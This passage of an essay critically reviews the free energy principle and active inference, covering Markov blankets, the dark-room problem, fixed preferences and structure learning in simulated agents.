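Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, checked the conditions in about the simplest systems that could meet them, linear ones with weak influences between the parts. In these systems, the correlation between inside and outside that remains despite the blanket depends on each blanket variable's influence on the outside multiplied by its influence on the inside. If every influence has a strength of 0.1, compared with 1 for each variable's pull towards its own average, a blanket of one sensory and one active variable leaves a correlation of only about 0.005, so it is only slightly imperfect.

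The limits on circulating flow are harder to meet, because this flow is proportional to the influences between the parts. To first order, Aguilera and colleagues can remove it only by making all these influences symmetrical and cutting the direct links from sensory to internal states and from active to external states. That leaves a chain of external, sensory, active and internal states, in that order, in which each interacts only with its neighbours. But living things seem to depend on asymmetries between inside and outside to regulate what passes through them.

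Their other objection is to inference "on average". The average motion through a point can differ from how the average itself moves. In their example, two variables spiral in towards a resting point. If you fix one variable and average the motion of the other over every trajectory that passes through that value, the result points away from the resting point, although the system is approaching it. Averaging has thrown away each trajectory's history. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the claim that a population maximises fitness on average, which says little about what any one organism will do next. (Enactivists, who think an organism's history shapes what matters to it, object on related grounds.)

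Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that missing influences do not generally produce a blanket, and work out exactly when they do. They then argue that blankets become likely in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours. The leak between an external and an internal variable is a sum of products, and it vanishes if the two share no blanket variables. If each is linked to 5 blanket variables chosen at random, the chance that they share none is 0.4% when there are 10 to choose from and 97.5% when there are 1,000.

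This is a good reason to think that most pairs of variables in a large system will be independent, but a blanket requires every pair to be. Links between neighbours are not random either. A sugar molecule just outside the membrane and an enzyme just inside it may well share neighbours, so the pairs that are not independent would tend to occur at the boundary. Heins and Da Costa leave checking realistic systems to future work.

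If nearly every large system had a Markov blanket, the principle could apply far more widely, but having a blanket would do very little to distinguish a mouse from a sand dune.

### Paths instead of a steady state

A later formulation, which Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) review in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, drops the steady state and works with paths. Instead of asking how often the mouse is at 38 °C, it asks how probable a whole history of temperatures is, given where the history began. Any history is possible if the random fluctuations push hard enough, but hard pushes are improbable. For a single variable, leaving aside a constant and a small correction, the surprise of a path is

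A = ∫ (ẋ − f(x))² / 4Γ dt

where ẋ is how fast the variable actually changes and f(x) is how fast it would change without fluctuations. Physicists call A the action. A mouse that starts at 38 °C and cools at the expected rate follows the path of least action, with A = 0. Staying at 38 °C for an hour would take a constant upward push of 0.5 °C an hour, which costs 3.1 nats.

Missing influences do produce a blanket when it is defined over paths. The action of the whole system is a sum of terms, one for each variable. No term contains both an internal and an external path if internal and external states don't directly influence each other and, as before, external states don't directly influence active states and internal states don't directly influence sensory states. If the fluctuations are also independent, the internal and external histories are independent given the starting point and the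 entire history of the blanket. The four-variable counterexample no longer applies, because the dependence in it came through the blanket's past, which is now part of the blanket.

The path formulation also suits an embryo or a mayfly, neither of which has much of a steady state. But it gives up an idea that motivated the theory, that living things stay within a narrow range of states and that this explains why they avoid surprising ones. A path need not stay within such a range. For most animals the least surprising path over a long enough period ends in death, so following it is no longer the same as surviving. Adding that the animal keeps to certain states would restore the link, but it would also bring back the steady state, or something close to it.

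The worry about averages also remains. The path of least action is the one the system would take without fluctuations, so a system that fluctuates won't follow it exactly.

### Blankets in models and blankets in the world

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets for networks of variables, where they show which variables a statistician can ignore once she knows certain others. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) calls these Pearl blankets. They are tools for analysis, and a different choice of variables may give a different, equally valid blanket. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. Philosophers have used blankets to argue about where the mind ends. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that the literature conflates the two kinds. They argue that Pearl blankets have empirical support but can do little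 to settle such philosophical questions, while Friston blankets could help settle them but need strong theoretical assumptions. Baltieri (2021), summarizing the paper, adds that conclusions about what really exists need extra metaphysical premises.

In his reply, *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) objects to the distinction between the two kinds of blanket. He also questions the related distinction between inference with a model and inference within a model, in light of instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools and need not describe the world literally. If the free-energy principle is only a tool, it is hard to accuse its users of mistaking the tool for the world. *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (2022) defends the principle against the same charge.

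The instrumentalist defence works, I mean to say, only for someone who is content with modest conclusions.

A biologist who treats the membrane as a convenient place to divide up her variables can't also cite the mathematics as proof that the cell ends there. *There is no “inference within a model”*, a commentary, makes a harsher case: it argues that the instrumentalist programme can't be viably developed and that neither kind of Markov blanket can settle where the mind ends.

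Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, think Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish too sharply between blankets as modelling tools and blankets as real boundaries. A scientist can begin with a blanket as a tool and then add the processes by which a real cell builds and repairs its membrane, so that the model makes increasingly specific claims about mechanisms. This seems right, although the support for a real boundary comes from the added biology.

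### Explanation or redescription?

Most of this dispute doesn't undermine predictive coding or active inference. These process theories specify a particular generative model, a family of beliefs and a procedure for updating them, so experiments on cells, brains and people can test their predictions. Biehl and colleagues say that their objections don't affect work that assumes from the start that an agent minimises free energy. Aguilera and colleagues agree that the process theories do not entirely depend on the principle, but think they get much of their intellectual and rhetorical support from it. The principle and the process theories seem to lend each other little support. Even a flawless proof of the lemma would not show that neurons signal prediction errors, and finding that they do would not repair the lemma.

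The principle alone explains little about behaviour. The mouse cools from 38 °C because it loses heat faster than it produces it. It can also be described as descending its own surprise curve, but that curve came from the cooling rate. If the mouse had settled at 30 °C, the same formula would have given a curve with its minimum at 30 °C, and the mouse would have been descending that curve instead.

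Defenders can answer that physics has similar principles. The principle of least action doesn't specify which forces exist, yet physicists find it extremely useful once they have supplied the forces. Friston and colleagues make a similar point, calling the general argument "just a theoretical exercise" in itself. They think it becomes interesting when someone writes down a generative model and uses the principle to build a system that settles into the corresponding steady state. That is a real use, but it is engineering, and the engineer supplies the model.

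### If the model belongs to the scientist

In the general argument, Friston and colleagues identify the generative model with the steady-state density over external and blanket states. This density describes how often those states occur over a long period, including states outside the mouse. Like a river's average depth over a century, it is a long-run statistic, and no part of the mouse contains it. A scientist works it out after choosing which variables to include and where to put the blanket.

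Even a simple mechanism can be a model in this sense. The Watt governor regulates a steam engine with two weighted arms that swing outwards as the engine speeds up, closing the steam valve. The angle of the arms tracks the engine's speed, so an observer can describe the governor as inferring the speed. Seth and colleagues say the governor is best thought of as *being* a model of its environment from the observer's point of view, rather than *having* one that it uses.

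If a mouse's model is of this kind, "rewriting the model" is a figure of speech. Suppose the mouse catches an infection and its temperature settles at 39 °C. Under the old density, 39 °C is 50 nats more surprising than 37 °C. Under a density that describes the feverish mouse, it is the least surprising temperature. One scientist might say that the dynamics have changed, so the mouse has a new steady state and is, strictly speaking, a new system. Another, who has watched mice for a year and found them feverish 2% of the time, might use a single density that covers both temperatures, under which 39 °C is only 3.9 nats more surprising than 37 °C. On her account, the model never changed. The two scientists agree about what happened to the mouse and differ only in how long a period they describe.

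The same reasoning covers larger changes, including changes in what an animal pursues. If the animal's own dynamics produce the change, a full enough description already includes it as something the animal was likely to do, just as a full description of a caterpillar includes its probable development into a moth. If the description leaves the change out, either it was incomplete or it no longer applies because there is now a different system to describe. In each case the scientist has kept or replaced a description, and the animal has not altered its model.

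This is the strongest objection to talking about agents that rewrite their own models, and it doesn't depend on the lemma's technical faults. Even if every system had a perfect blanket and the lemma held for all of them, the model would still be a description of what the system does.

### If the brain has a model

The alternative is that brains physically encode a generative model and use it. In predictive coding, for example, the connection strengths between neurons store the model's parameters, and neural activity carries predictions and errors. A change in the model is then an event in the brain that happens at a particular place and time.

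The two views differ on when a mouse's model changes after the mouse breaks its leg. On the descriptive view, the model changes at once, because it is the density that describes the mouse's dynamics, and those have changed. On the realist view, the mouse's brain still predicts a healthy leg, and the mouse stumbles until its brain updates those predictions. A model in the brain can therefore change while the rest of the animal stays the same. It can also be false or out of date, which a steady-state density can't be, because the density is defined as whatever the system does in the long run.

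Seth and colleagues suggest preferring the realist view when the hypothesis that a system has a model leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. A governor fails this test because we can already predict everything it does from its mechanics. A mouse might pass if experimenters could find the connections that store its expectations about a maze and alter them to make it turn towards food that was never there, since they could not have predicted that turn from a description of the mouse's past behaviour.

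A mouse that passes the test for expectations might still fail it for preferences. Active inference puts both in one generative model, but a brain might store its expectations about food and its drive to eat in different forms. A change of preference counts as the mouse rewriting its model only if something in the mouse encodes the preference and the mouse's own activity can alter it.

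## The dark-room objection and the appeal to fixed preferences

If animals act only to avoid surprise, they should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing there changes. But real animals play, explore and look for food. The usual answer to this "dark-room problem" is that an animal's model already assigns a low probability to living in such a room. This answer works only if the animal has some preferences that it can't unlearn.

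### The room and the model

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the objection as a dialogue in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Chris Thornton, who speaks for information theory, presents it as a dilemma. If surprise only reflects how often each sensation occurs, an agent can minimise it by going to the least stimulating place it can find. If surprise depends on how the agent interprets the world, almost any behaviour counts as avoiding surprise under some interpretation. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that differ only in how they assign probabilities. All four minimise surprise and see the same blob of pink pixels. One crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view, one does nothing, one wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and one recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

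Friston accepts that surprise depends on the model, and bases his reply on that dependence. A dark room has low entropy, but an agent minimises its average surprise under its own model. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each of ten daytime scenes a probability of 0.099. Outdoors, where the ten scenes turn up equally often, the entropy is 2.30 nats and the average surprise is 2.31 nats. In the room, the entropy is zero because the animal sees only darkness, but its surprise is 4.61 nats every time it looks. The animal should therefore leave. A cave-dwelling animal would give darkness a high probability and stay, and Friston points out that such animals exist.

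This answers the objection only while the model stays the same. In active inference, an agent can learn probabilities by counting how often things happen. Suppose the animal's initial probabilities count as much as 100 past observations, and a rockfall shuts it in the room. After nine observations of darkness, the probability of darkness is 10/109 and that of each daytime scene is 9.9/109, so the room is slightly less surprising than the world outside. After 1,000 observations, darkness has a surprise of 0.09 nats and each daytime scene has 4.71. If the way out then reopened, an animal that acted only to avoid surprise would stay in the room.

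Friston's own illustration has the same problem. He compares entering the dark room to arriving at a football match and finding the ground empty. This is surprising until you find an explanation or a new model, such as that you came a day early. But someone who realises this stops being surprised without leaving the ground. Friston also says that priors are "updated and optimized to minimize free energy because they are part of the model". If that were true of every prior, the animal could revise its priors until the dark room no longer surprised it.

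### The exchange of 2020

The psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the objection in 2020 in *The Dark Room Problem*. They repeat Klein's point that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, because it gets steadily worse until the agent dies. An agent that only minimises prediction error has no reason to mind this if it predicts it correctly, so hunger would not give it a reason to leave.

Sun and Firestone agree that Friston's reply explains why the agent leaves the dark room, but they worry about what else it would explain. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger in them, then perhaps they dance because they predict that they won't stay still. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner similarly explained talking to oneself as "self-reinforcement". Noam Chomsky objected that this was either false or flexible enough to explain anything, and Sun and Firestone think the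 same objection applies to self-prediction.

One reply, which Seth, Millidge and colleagues give in *Curious Inferences*, appeals to curiosity. They argue that an agent minimising free energy over a long period has to learn about its surroundings, so it will accept more prediction error now to have less later. Expected free energy rewards this kind of learning, and the agent can learn nothing more from a room it already knows. They concede that this may not explain in detail why people ride roller coasters or read poetry.

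Minimising free energy doesn't by itself require an agent to minimise expected free energy, so this reply needs an extra assumption. Curiosity alone also doesn't keep an agent alive. In their frozen-lake test, Sajid and colleagues included an agent with no preferences. The goal and a hole in the ice could each be in one of two places, so falling into the hole was just as informative as reaching the goal, and the agent did each about half the time. Sajid and colleagues add that in an unchanging environment the agent would eventually have little left to learn and would stop behaving purposefully.

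The other reply, from Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark in *Controlled Optimism*, is that agents must predict favourable outcomes and then act to bring them about. For example, an animal's body may go on predicting adequate glucose throughout a famine, which keeps the animal foraging. Such predictions have high precision from birth. Others gain precision through habit, or from parents and peers, and can lose it again. A child who thinks she is brilliant at maths may discover that she isn't and revise her view of herself.

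Sun and Firestone answer both replies in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. Against the appeal to the long run, they ask how long the "long run" is, since a terminally ill patient who takes one last exciting trip is unlikely to be investing in better predictions. Against the appeal to optimistic predictions, they describe a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. Every prediction about the body comes true there, yet most people would still want to leave. One could add optimistic predictions about seeing friends and going on hikes, but people call a prediction optimistic when it matches what they want. Sun and Firestone therefore suspect that this reply brings desires back under another name.

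They also raise the case of someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight and asks friends to stop them. If predictions fulfil themselves, this one should make the person drink more. Active inference can explain the case if it keeps forecasts separate from preferences, as its account of planning does. The drinker then forecasts one outcome and prefers another. But Van de Cruys and colleagues can't easily give this explanation, since they hold that goals and predictions don't differ in any essential way.

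The Homeostatic Room is the more serious problem. It suggests that even a fixed preference for staying alive isn't enough to explain why people leave.

### Preferences that experience cannot change

Da Costa and colleagues state the missing assumption. On their account, agents are born with preferences essential to survival, and experience never updates them because the parameters of these preferences have infinitely precise hyperpriors. Humans, for example, have prior preferences for a body temperature of around 37 °C and for levels of oxygen, carbon dioxide and glucose within a certain range.

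A hyperprior is a prior over the parameters of another prior, and its precision determines how much evidence it takes to change those parameters. In the example of the trapped animal, the initial probabilities had the weight of 100 observations. If that weight is N, the animal needs about 0.089N observations of darkness before the room becomes less surprising than daylight. If N is infinite, this never happens.

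There is a good argument for building some preferences this way. An animal can't learn by trial and error that it should mind suffocating, because the first serious error would kill it. Natural selection can instill this aversion instead. Animals that got used to too little oxygen would have died younger and left fewer descendants, so later generations would mostly be animals that never got used to it. Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, describes natural selection as optimising the structure of models over evolutionary time. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of priors that an animal can inherit.

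The body can then enforce these preferences. According to Friston, an animal's anatomy can contain implicit priors, such as the assumption about surrounding light implied by the wavelengths its photoreceptors respond to. A reflex that makes an animal breathe harder when carbon dioxide builds up could similarly embody a preference, without storing it where ordinary learning could change it. Even if an animal's brain came to prefer low oxygen, the rest of its body would still need the usual amount.

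Everything outside this fixed core can still be learned. An animal can revise its beliefs about where food is, which smells mean danger and how to open a nut, while judging the results by the same standard. The precision doesn't have to be infinite. An animal that makes one observation a minute for ten years makes about 5.3 million, so in the example a weight of 60 million would still outweigh all of them combined.

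### Which preferences are fixed?

This account of breathing is convincing, but how far it extends is less clear. Da Costa and colleagues give example conditions rather than a complete list, and the Homeostatic Room satisfies all of them. In the dialogue, Friston relied on something broader, agents that predict "rich stimulating environments". If a preference for variety is also inborn and fixed, the Homeostatic Room is surprising after all.

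But once a theory includes a fixed preference for variety, it is hard to know where to stop adding others. Sun and Firestone quote an earlier suggestion that the brain has a prior against being alone. One could add priors for music, children and mountains, and each would explain the behaviour it was added to explain. To avoid this, researchers need independent evidence for each fixed preference. For instance, they could check whether it appears in animals that have had no chance to learn it, and whether it survives long experience of the opposite. A theory that listed its fixed preferences in advance and passed such tests wouldn't be trivial.

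Klein, commenting on the exchange, wants a theory that both fits the behaviour and explains how brains actually produce motivation with limited space, speed and energy. A list of inborn preferences doesn't explain this unless it comes with an account of how the brain or body implements them.

### Tastes, set points and fasts

Acquired tastes show that the fixed part can't include everything people prefer. Many people dislike coffee at first and later enjoy it. Someone who comes to enjoy black decaffeinated coffee seems to have acquired a new preference, rather than just a new way to satisfy an old one, such as a preference for alertness or sugar. Sajid and colleagues allow for this, since their agents can learn preferences from the outcomes they achieve.

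Learned preferences are compatible with a fixed core, but they reopen the dark-room problem for everything outside it. Someone who learned to love hiking could perhaps also learn to love the Homeostatic Room after enough years in it.

Bodily set points are a more direct test because they are in the core. Someone developing a fever may shiver at 38 °C until they reach 39 °C, which a fixed preference for 37 °C would not explain. The obvious repair is to make the preference conditional, so that it is 37 °C when healthy and higher during an infection. Natural selection could supply such a rule, because infections have been common throughout animal history, and the rule itself never has to change.

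Altitude is a little harder to explain with an inborn rule. After some days in high mountains, people breathe more, and their blood settles at a lower level of carbon dioxide than at sea level. When they come back down, they go on breathing more for a while, so the rule would have to depend on where they have recently been as well as where they are now. A fixed preference for a wide range of levels would avoid this complication, but it wouldn't explain why the body keeps to one level within the range and later to another. An inborn rule with some memory could explain it, but then evolution fixes a procedure for setting preferences, and the preferences themselves vary with experience.

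Sun and Firestone use fasting as a counterexample to the idea that no evidence can change certain predictions, such as "I drink water when I'm thirsty". People on a religious fast or a hunger strike seem to change this kind of prediction. Adding exceptions to the prediction doesn't help, because nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals. This is a strong argument against fixed rules about behaviour, but Da Costa and colleagues propose fixed preferences about the state of the body. A healthy person can fast from dawn to sunset while their glucose stays within its normal range.

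A hunger strike eventually takes the body out of that range, but it doesn't refute the proposal, because a stronger preference can outweigh a fixed one. Suppose a striker's fixed preferences give probability 0.95 to being well nourished and 0.05 to starving, while an acquired preference gives 0.999 to staying loyal to their cause and 0.001 to betraying it. If the outcomes are certain, the total surprise under these preferences is about 3.0 nats for refusing food and 7.0 for eating. The striker refuses food while still preferring not to starve, which is presumably how most hunger strikers feel. The same calculation works for someone who gives up their life for others.

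Van de Cruys and colleagues explain cases such as hunger strikes by saying that social or ideological expectations can temporarily have higher precision than bodily ones, and that "there are no fixed hierarchies". This fits the fixed-preference view if the cause has become more important to the hunger striker, but not if the preference for food has weakened, because experience would then have changed something the hyperprior was supposed to keep fixed. In principle, the two explanations predict different levels of felt hunger.

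Self-sacrifice is therefore compatible with fixed survival preferences. But these preferences ensure only that a person always minds dying, not that the person will choose to live. Self-sacrifice may have persisted under natural selection because learning goals from parents and peers is usually useful, even if it occasionally leads someone to die for a cause.

### Derived or added?

Da Costa and colleagues propose the infinitely precise hyperpriors but don't derive them from the free-energy principle. The closest they come is when they describe a system's steady-state density as its preferences. Any system with a steady state would then have preferences, which would stay the same as long as the steady state lasted. But a long-run description of a system doesn't show that learning can't change a preference encoded in its brain.

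When De Vries turns to planning, he explicitly adds the assumption that the agent has priors encoding the future states it desires. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* credits such preferences with solving the dark-room problem, but also finds that what counts as the minimum of free energy depends on whether one assumes them. So minimising free energy can't determine whether the agent has these preferences.

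Friston could reply that evolution also minimises free energy, so the principle explains the preferences on a longer timescale. In the dialogue, he claims that each environment has a single optimal model, the one with the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that a woodland supports many kinds of animal, and that the theory doesn't specify which way of life to assess or over what period. His objection seems right. Natural selection also favours reproduction, which doesn't always keep surprise low for as long as possible. Many salmon, for example, die soon after spawning. We would have to observe salmon before we could say that their model predicts this death.

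Even if evolution did minimise free energy, that would explain why animals start with certain preferences, but not necessarily why they can't change them. Selection often favours learning, as it presumably did for tastes in food. Oxygen is different because mistakes about it kill too quickly to learn from, but that is a fact about bodies that doesn't follow from the free-energy principle.

An infinitely precise hyperprior stops an agent from revising a preference in response to what it observes, but an injury or a drug could still alter whatever encodes that preference. Someone who takes an appetite suppressant may be deliberately acting on their own body to want less food, rather than learning from experience that hunger is normal.

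## Learning a new model structure, and the limits of a fixed set of hypotheses

Learning changes what a person or animal thinks the world contains more often than it changes what they want. A hungry animal can learn how often a smell means food, but it can't suspect a baited trap until its model includes the hypothesis that the smell could come from one. Active inference has a fairly detailed account of how an agent could get a new hypothesis. The main dispute is whether simulated agents gain new hypotheses or only start using ones that their designers had already built in.

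### Changing the prior instead of the posterior

Friston and colleagues treat selecting a model's structure as a third way to minimise variational free energy, alongside inferring states and learning parameters. It is the slowest of the three, and the agent does it only once it has enough data to compare candidate structures.

During inference and learning, the agent updates the posterior while the prior stays fixed. After seeing the data, it can instead search for a different prior closer to the posterior, which lowers the complexity term of free energy. Changing the prior in this way changes the model's structure, because a prior can encode a structure. *A tutorial on group effective connectivity analysis, part 2* (2019) explains that a model lacking certain connections is the full model whose priors fix those connections at zero.

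Bayesian model reduction makes the comparison cheap. According to *Bayesian model reduction* (2018), it evaluates a reduced model using only the priors and approximate posteriors of the full one. Suppose the agent learns by counting. Let a stand for the full model's prior counts, α for its posterior counts, and a′ for the reduced model's prior counts. Then

α′ = α + a′ − a

ln P(o|a′) − ln P(o|a) = ln B(α′) − ln B(a′) − ln B(α) + ln B(a)

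where B is the beta function. For two whole-number counts, B(x,y) = (x−1)!(y−1)!/(x+y−1)!. The first line gives the posterior counts the agent would have reached if it had started from the reduced prior, and the second gives the reduced model's advantage in log evidence. The observations themselves don't appear, so the agent doesn't have to remember them or learn everything again. That is partly why researchers have proposed that brains do something similar during sleep or quiet reflection.

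Suppose an animal visits a berry patch ten times and finds food on eight visits. Its full model starts with counts of (1,1), which make every success rate equally likely, and ends with (9,3). A reduced model, based on the assumption that this patch is like the other good patches the animal knows, starts with (8,2) and would have ended with (16,4). The ten observations, in the order they came, have a probability of 1 in 495 under the full model and about 1 in 215 under the reduced one, a difference in log evidence of 0.83 nats in favor of the reduced model.

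This is weak evidence, with odds of only about 2.3 to 1. A difference of 3 nats would give odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of 0.95 if the two models started out equally plausible. A reduced model with counts that favor a bad patch, (2,8), would have scored 3.26 nats worse than the full model.

The comparison is fair only if the animal had the (8,2) model before it saw the data. If it could invent any prior afterwards, it would choose one that put all its probability on a success rate of exactly 0.8, and this would beat the full model by 1.20 nats whether or not the true rate was 0.8. Friston and colleagues avoid this by choosing from a set of candidates. A fixed set of hypotheses is therefore a safeguard as well as a limitation, and any theory that lets agents add hypotheses freely has to explain what stops them from adding one to fit every coincidence in the data.

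### Spare slots

Reduction can only simplify a model the agent already has. *Supervised structure learning* (2023) contrasts this top-down approach with a bottom-up one, in which the model expands to accommodate new data. Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020), in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, combined the two by giving an agent spare hypotheses, or slots, that initially predict nothing in particular.

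In one experiment, an agent saw animals that were big or small, grey or colourful, and had wings or gills. Each of the eight combinations was a different animal, such as a hawk, parrot, minnow or sturgeon. The experimenters blanked one or more of the eight slots in the agent's model, so that a blank slot predicted every feature about equally, and then showed the agent animals without telling it what they were.

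The agent fills a blank slot because the slot explains an unfamiliar animal better than the familiar concepts do. Suppose animals have three features, each familiar concept gives a probability of 0.95 to each of its own features, and the new animal differs from the nearest familiar one in a single feature. The nearest concept gives the new combination a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045, while the blank slot, which gives every feature 0.5, gives it 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The agent therefore infers that the animal is new and learns its features in the blank slot. If the familiar concepts were vaguer and gave each feature only 0.8, the nearest one would give the combination 0.128, slightly more than the blank slot, and the agent would broaden that old concept to include the new animal.

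In the simulations, an agent with one blank slot identified every animal correctly after about 50 exposures. With all four bird slots blank, it reached 92.5% to 98.8% accuracy in six runs out of eight. In the other two, it failed to learn one bird and scored 72.5%, in one case because it mostly mistook parrots for hawks. With all eight slots blank, average accuracy was 81%. Agents that began with the distinction between birds and fish did better, reaching 93% to 98% in seven runs out of eight, so learning broad categories before narrow ones seems to help.

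The agent also has to avoid filling slots needlessly. In another test, it knew seven animals, saw only those for 80 trials, and left the eighth slot blank. It began using the slot when the experimenters introduced a hawk. Smith and colleagues also add model reduction, which lets the agent reset a filled slot that its data don't support and reuse it later.

They call this "effective" expansion because the modeller fixes the number of slots in advance. The agent had eight hypotheses from the beginning, although some were empty.

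### Finding a rule among 81 candidates

The agent has a harder problem in Friston and colleagues' December 2025 simulation. There are three balls, each red, green or blue, and the agent can look at only one at a time. It can also choose a colour and find out whether it was correct. The correct colour is green if the centre ball is green, the left ball's colour if the centre ball is red, and the right ball's colour if the centre ball is blue. The agent doesn't know this rule, but it knows everything else about the game, including that the balls keep their colours during a trial.

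The researchers also supply the candidate rules. There are 432 combinations of ball colours, gaze and choice, and each could be correct or incorrect, so there are 2^432 possible rules. To shorten the list, they assume that the colour of one ball indicates which ball's colour to choose. Any of the three balls could be the indicator, and there are 27 ways to assign its three colours to the three positions. This makes 81 rules, including the true rule and a few duplicates.

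Picking one possibility out of 2^432 takes 432 bits of information, while picking one out of 81 takes 6.3. By that measure, the researchers supplied more than 98% of the information before the agent looked at its first ball. This count is slightly unfair, because nearly all the excluded possibilities are arbitrary lists that nobody would call rules, but the agent still only has to recognise the rule rather than think of it.

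The agent then works as follows.

1. It starts with the average of the 81 rules as its prior.
2. It chooses where to look and which colour to pick by expected free energy, with an added term for how much the outcome would tell it about which rule is right.
3. After each outcome it updates its counts, and uses Bayesian model reduction to rescore all 81 rules.
4. When the best rule leads all the others combined by 16 nats, or odds of about nine million to one, the agent adopts it.

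In the example run, the agent reached the threshold on trial 18. From then on, it got as many correct outcomes as the game allowed and no incorrect ones. Friston and colleagues compare this to an "aha moment", but some of the sudden improvement must be due to other changes the simulation made once the agent selected a rule. Until then, the agent's preferences had been uninformative, so it didn't favor correct answers over incorrect ones. The simulation then gave it a preference for correct answers and a strong aversion to incorrect ones, and let it plan two moves ahead.

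Leaving the preferences off at first made sense because they would have given the agent a strong reason not to choose a colour, and it would then have learned little about the rule. The informative preferences assign relative log-probabilities of 2 to correct feedback, −6 to incorrect feedback and 0 to no feedback. A blind guess has a one in three chance of being right, so it would average −3.3, compared with 0 for no feedback.

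Over 64 games, an agent that sought information only about the colours of the balls took 28.5 trials on average to find the rule. When it also sought information about parameters and models, this fell to 19.4, and its average score (correct minus incorrect outcomes) rose from 89.2 to 150. When it sought no information, it failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half the games. These averages don't separate the effect of seeking information about models, the new element, from that of seeking information about parameters. The evidence for the new element alone comes from a single run, in which removing it left two rules undecided after 32 trials.

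In one of the 64 games, the agent adopted a wrong rule after only six trials. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that a high threshold can't rule out such errors, and suggest using the task to study the tendency of people with schizophrenia to jump to conclusions. But if the agent's odds of nine million to one were accurate, even one such error would be extraordinarily unlikely, so the scheme probably overstates the evidence, at least in some games.

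Such a mistake could also be hard to undo. Friston and colleagues say that multiplying the chosen rule's counts by a large number, such as 512, can stop the agent from exploring further. The agent would then need very many contrary observations to abandon the rule. They also mention leaving the counts small instead, which keeps the agent "impressionable".

### Ducks, geese and pigeonholes

Rutar, de Wolff and colleagues (2022) had already objected to the spare-slot approach, and their objection applies equally to a list of 81 rules. They argue that filling a slot is only parameter learning, because the set of hypotheses stays the same and one of them is merely relabeled from "unused" to "used". They then prove that an agent with a fixed set must fail in one of two ways if the world contains more categories than the agent has hypotheses.

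In their proof, a hypothesis represents a category if it is the most probable hypothesis for every member of that category. The agent is blind to any category that no hypothesis represents. If every category is represented, at least two must share a hypothesis, because there are fewer hypotheses than categories. The agent then conflates the categories that share one.

In the example of conflation, someone sees ducks and geese in the park and takes them for a single kind of bird, the "guck". In the example of blindness, someone who knows only flamingos, geese and swans meets an ostrich. It looks like a different one of these birds depending on the distance and the light, so no single hypothesis covers ostriches.

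The proof is valid, but its premise is open to question. Rutar and colleagues defend it by noting that people learn to recognise a great many things and that new categories, such as neutrinos, tweets and bitcoin, keep appearing. However, a model can build hypotheses by combining features. Three features with two values each gave Smith and colleagues eight animals, and twenty would give more than a million combinations. A fixed model could therefore represent many new categories, provided that they differed in features it already had, though bitcoin probably doesn't meet that condition.

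The proof also applies to people, who have a finite number of concepts at any given moment. If the world has more categories than that, everyone is conflating or missing some of them. Rutar and colleagues accept that people do this from time to time, but object that a fixed model stays stuck, whereas a child who believes in gucks eventually learns that ducks and geese are different. But the proof shows only that a fixed model will always get some category wrong, not that it will always get the same one wrong. An agent that can reset its slots could free one for geese by giving up a concept it no longer uses. Over a lifetime, it would have to keep forgetting old concepts to learn new ones, which doesn't seem to be how people usually learn.

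Rutar and colleagues call for "structure learning proper", meaning changes to a model that Bayesian updating of parameters can't explain by itself. These include adding a value to a variable, adding a variable, and adding or removing a connection. They list possible conditions for each change but leave the question of which ones hold in people to further research.

### Doesn't statistics already have a solution?

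Bayesian non-parametric models don't fix the number of hypotheses in advance. In the best-known version, the Chinese restaurant process, each new observation either joins an existing cluster, with a probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one. If the parameter that controls how readily new clusters form is 1, the tenth observation has a prior probability of 1/10 of starting one. A duck-watcher with such a model could always add another kind of bird.

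Rutar and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't solve their problem. First, as far as they know, these models can't discover new variables or add and remove causal connections, changes they consider central to human thought. Second, the models are built on the assumption that a structure should change only to make future observations more probable. People might use a different standard, for example by accepting a less probable explanation because it is more informative.

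The objection about variables looks too strong. Smith and colleagues mention a related method, the Indian buffet process, which allows a potentially infinite number of hidden factors and so comes close to adding variables. The objection about standards is better, but it concerns how well the models describe people and doesn't show that an agent built this way would get stuck. Deciding between standards would take experiments in which they predict different changes, and human data on structure learning are still limited.

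### An agent that builds its model from nothing

Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) start without a list of states in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*. Their agent plays an arcade game on a 12-by-9-pixel grid. It moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, and rows of targets disappear when the ball hits them, but only the central targets earn a reward. The agent is penalized for missing the ball, and for letting a bomb land on the paddle unless the ball is there to protect it.

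First, the paddle moves at random for 10,000 frames. The procedure sorts the 111 input channels into 19 groups whose observations carry information about one another, and gives each group its own hidden state. It then processes more random games, adding states and transitions as new ones occur. After each game it removes transitions to penalized states, along with any state that has no path to or from a reward within 32 steps. It repeats this until the model contains routes that lead from reward to reward without end. Finally, the agent uses the model to choose its moves, and keeps adding and removing states as it plays.

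The middle phase took about 170 games and left 986 states after pruning. In the last phase, the agent played perfectly from its first game, collecting the maximum of 11 rewards in 200 frames with no losses. The model stopped growing at 1,037 states, after about 20 games. When the researchers ended the middle phase earlier, with routes among 32 rewarded states instead of 64, the agent began to miss the ball after about 200 frames.

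This partly answers Rutar and colleagues. The procedure adds states without a preset total, and its initial grouping of observations also finds variables and connections, which are changes they thought non-parametric models couldn't make. But the procedure finds variables and connections only at the start, from random play. If a new kind of object appeared later, the last phase could add states for it but would not regroup the observations.

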